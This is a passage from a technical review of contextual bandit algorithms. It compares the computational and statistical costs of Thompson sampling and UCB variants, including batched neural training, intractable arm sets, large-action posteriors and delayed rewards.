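NeuralTS avoids drawing weights. Drawing all 7,460 of them from the Gaussian posterior would require factorising the matrix. Xu and colleagues give this factorisation as the main reason to avoid Laplace approximations in large models. A standard factorisation takes about p³/3 multiplications, or 138 billion here, but the algorithm can instead update the factor after each round, as it can with the inverse, which takes on the order of p². Scoring an arm with the drawn weights then takes p multiplications, whereas computing its full-matrix bound takes p². With more than a few arms, drawing the weights would therefore take less arithmetic than computing the bounds, but just as much memory.

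*Bandits Under The Influence (Extended Version)* (2020) describes a shortcut for a linear recommendation problem. The algorithm keeps a single sampled parameter vector and updates it with each new reward plus fresh noise. This avoids a new factorisation, but the old noise stays in the vector, so consecutive draws are similar.

Similar draws reduce how much the algorithm learns. In the two-arm linear example from the first section, LinTS chooses the second arm with probability 0.32. If it faces the same choice 50 times before the next update, it tries that arm about 16 times with independent draws, but either 50 times or never with a single reused draw. The expected loss over those rounds is the same, but with the reused draw the algorithm learns about only one of the arms.

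Each new LMC-TS draw with 100 steps takes 746,000 random numbers, but computing the gradients takes far more work. The diagonal versions of NeuralTS and NeuralUCB need a fiftieth as much work as LMC-TS if they train only every 50 rounds. They can train this rarely because they store their uncertainty, as an ensemble does by keeping several networks. A random draw from stored uncertainty takes almost no work.

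### How rarely a bound needs retraining

Gu, Karbasi and colleagues (2021), in *Batched Neural Bandits*, studied how much retraining NeuralUCB can skip. Their algorithm, BatchNeuralUCB, freezes the network and the formula for the bound, uses them for a whole batch of rounds, and then retrains. With B batches of equal length, its regret is of order

d̃√T + d̃T/B,

where d̃ is the effective dimension. About √T batches are therefore enough to keep the order of the original bound. For 10,000 rounds, that means 100 training runs instead of 10,000.

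A second version starts a new batch when the determinant of U has grown by a set factor, which means the algorithm has learned enough about new directions in gradient-feature space. It needs on the order of d̃ log(TK) batches. With four arms and an effective dimension of 14, this is about 150 batches for 10,000 rounds and 210 for a million, ignoring constants. The equal-length schedule needs 100 and 1,000, so in theory the adaptive one needs fewer batches only in long runs. It reduces training but not the work of updating the matrix, because the algorithm must keep U⁻¹ up to date to track the determinant.

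In the experiments, the adaptive schedule was better even in short runs. On Mushroom, with 2,000 rounds and at most 250 batches, its average regret was 20% higher than that of NeuralUCB retrained every round, and it ran eight times as fast. Training 250 times instead of 2,000 is also an eightfold reduction, so training must have taken nearly all the running time. On a synthetic problem with a cosine reward, nearly all the batched versions had less than twice the regret of the unbatched original and took about a tenth of the time.

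Salgia and colleagues also found that batched training gave comparable regret in much less time, for NeuralUCB and for their NeuralGCB. In their bound for NeuralGCB, the batch size appears only in an additive term. NeuralTS could use the same schedules and still draw fresh samples within a batch, but Gu and colleagues proved their theorem only for the upper confidence bound.

### Large and continuous sets of arms

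So far, the algorithm could score every arm. This is impossible when the arms are all the points in a region, or all the routes through a city. For a linear model, Thompson sampling then needs only a posterior draw and a procedure that finds the best arm for known parameters, as Li, Jamieson and Jain (2023), in *Optimal Exploration is no harder than Thompson Sampling*, point out. For routes, the draw gives every road a travel time, and an ordinary shortest-path algorithm does the rest. LinUCB has to maximise

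xᵀθ̂ + α√(xᵀV⁻¹x),

and the second term doesn't split into a separate contribution from each road.

Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025) show in *Tractable Instances of Bilinear Maximization* that even getting within a certain fixed percentage of the highest LinUCB score is NP-hard when the arm set consists of all vectors x with Σ|xᵢ|^q ≤ 1, for some q greater than 2. The problem is also hard on a cube, where each feature can take any value from −1 to 1.

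The cube shows why. If θ̂ is zero, only the bonus matters, and it is highest at a corner, where every feature is either −1 or 1. A corner divides the features into two groups by sign. Suppose some pairs of features are linked, and V⁻¹ makes xᵀV⁻¹x equal to a constant plus the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over the linked pairs. A linked pair adds 4 if its features are in different groups and nothing otherwise. Finding the highest bonus then means finding the division that separates the most linked pairs. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

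With 100 features, the cube has about 10³⁰ corners. After drawing θ̃, Thompson sampling picks a corner with 100 comparisons, setting each feature to 1 if its sampled weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative.

LinUCB can fail if it maximizes its upper bound only approximately. Suppose the reward is x and the two arms are x = 0.9 and x = 1. The upper bound for the first arm is 90% of that for the second, so an algorithm that accepts anything within 10% of the maximum may play the first arm forever. It would lose 0.1 per round, or 1,000 in 10,000 rounds. Zhang, Hadiji and Combes conclude that the permitted error must shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that is about 1%.

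This hardness result concerns the worst case, and some continuous sets are easy. The LinUCB score is convex in x, so on a set with flat faces its maximum is at a corner, and the algorithm can check every corner if there are few. Checking 200 corners with 100 features takes about two million operations. For ellipsoids centred at zero, Zhang, Hadiji and Combes give two algorithms that take on the order of d³ operations, and used them to solve problems with more than 1,000 features.

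Thompson sampling can thus make an intractable choice easy, but its regret guarantee has the extra factor of √d for these same large sets of arms.

Neural networks lose much of this computational advantage, because finding the input with the highest output is difficult even for a single known network.

Large finite sets of arms can also make the posterior itself require a lot of memory and time. Suppose each arm has its own d parameters and the arms' errors are related. Aouali (2026) notes in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* that a joint posterior over K arms then needs memory of order K²d² and time of order K³d³. With 1,000 arms and 20 features, the covariance matrix takes up 1.6 gigabytes, and one update takes about eight trillion operations.

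Aouali's mixed-effect Thompson sampling assumes that the arms are related only through L shared factors, such as product categories. It draws the shared factors first, then each arm's parameters separately. This reduces memory to order (L² + K)d² and time to order (L³ + K)d³. With ten factors, the method needs 1.8 megabytes and 16 million operations. A UCB algorithm could use the same structure to compute its bonuses, so the reduction comes from the simpler posterior and not from the random draw.

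### Waiting for rewards

When rewards arrive late, a deterministic rule with a fixed bound makes the same choice whenever the same contexts recur. Chapelle and Li measured the effect of delay in a simulation of news recommendation without contexts. The simulation had ten articles with an average click rate of 0.5 and replaced one about every 1,000 steps. The table shows the regret after a million steps when feedback arrived at different intervals.

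| Steps between updates | UCB | Thompson sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.65 |
| 32 | 28,148 | 9,451 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.22 |
| 316 | 77,687 | 21,594 | 3.60 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.82 |

The longest delay multiplied UCB's regret by 9.4 and Thompson sampling's by 6.5. Most of the relative gap between them existed without any delay, probably because UCB used a theoretical bound instead of a tuned one. Delay increased the ratio of UCB's regret to Thompson sampling's by about 44%. New articles may explain much of this increase, because UCB gives an untried article a very high score and keeps showing it until the next feedback arrives.

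Chapelle and Li also tested UCB and Thompson sampling on a record of 34 million Yahoo visits, with updates every 10, 30 or 60 minutes. UCB did well with the shortest delay but much worse with longer ones, and Thompson sampling was clearly ahead at one hour. In the later NeuralTS experiments, larger batches likewise hurt NeuralUCB more than NeuralTS.

A UCB algorithm can avoid playing the same arm throughout a batch by updating the matrix V while it waits for rewards, because V depends on which arms the algorithm has played but not on their rewards. In the two-arm example, LinUCB with frozen scores of 0.70 and 0.60 would play the first arm in all 100 rounds of a batch. If it updated only the bonuses, it would play the second arm in rounds 8, 30 and 100. LinTS with a frozen posterior would still explore much more, playing the second arm about 32 times.

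The smaller bonuses aren't valid confidence intervals, because the missing rewards haven't yet improved the predictions. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (Yu and Oh, 2026) uses the idea and keeps the guarantee. Its algorithm, BLCE, rules out arms that are almost certainly worse and uses the updated uncertainty to explore the rest. If the sets of arms are drawn independently from one distribution, BLCE's regret is optimal up to logarithmic factors with only about log log T updates from rewards.

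Yu and Oh also give formulas for the computation that other algorithms need. The next table shows the results for 20 features, ten arms and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

| Algorithm | Updates from rewards | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| UCB that updates only after enough new information | 184 | 6.7 million |
| Batched Thompson sampling | 92 | 6.0 million |
| BLCE | 2 | 89 million |

UCB and Thompson sampling need almost the same amount of computation. BLCE needs over ten times as much, so it makes sense when each update is burdensome for other reasons, such as privacy checks or human review.

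*Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (Moghimi, Jose and Moothedath, 2025) adapts both NeuralUCB and NeuralTS to random delays. Its Delayed NeuralUCB adds an arm's gradient features to the matrix only when the reward arrives, although the features are known as soon as the arm is chosen. The regret bound is the usual one plus a term of order d̃^1.5·D·(log T)^1.5, where d̃ is the effective dimension and D is at least twice the average delay. The added term doesn't grow with √T, but with an effective dimension of 14 and an average delay of 100 rounds, it exceeds the usual term until about 200 million rounds, ignoring constants.

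Thompson sampling also learns less when rewards are late. The bound in *Impatient Bandits* (2025) shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of earlier users whose final outcomes are known. If only half of the outcomes have arrived, the bound is about 41% higher than if all of them had. Early signals that predict the final outcome can recover some of this loss, but drawing more random samples can't.

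Thompson sampling can also explore too much when few rounds remain to use what it learns. In batched tests with short runs, *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (2025) found that simple policies that explore uniformly at random consistently beat Thompson sampling. One reason is that Thompson sampling does not account for how many rounds remain. Chapelle and Li had found that narrowing the posterior often lowered average regret in shorter runs but also made regret very large in some of them.
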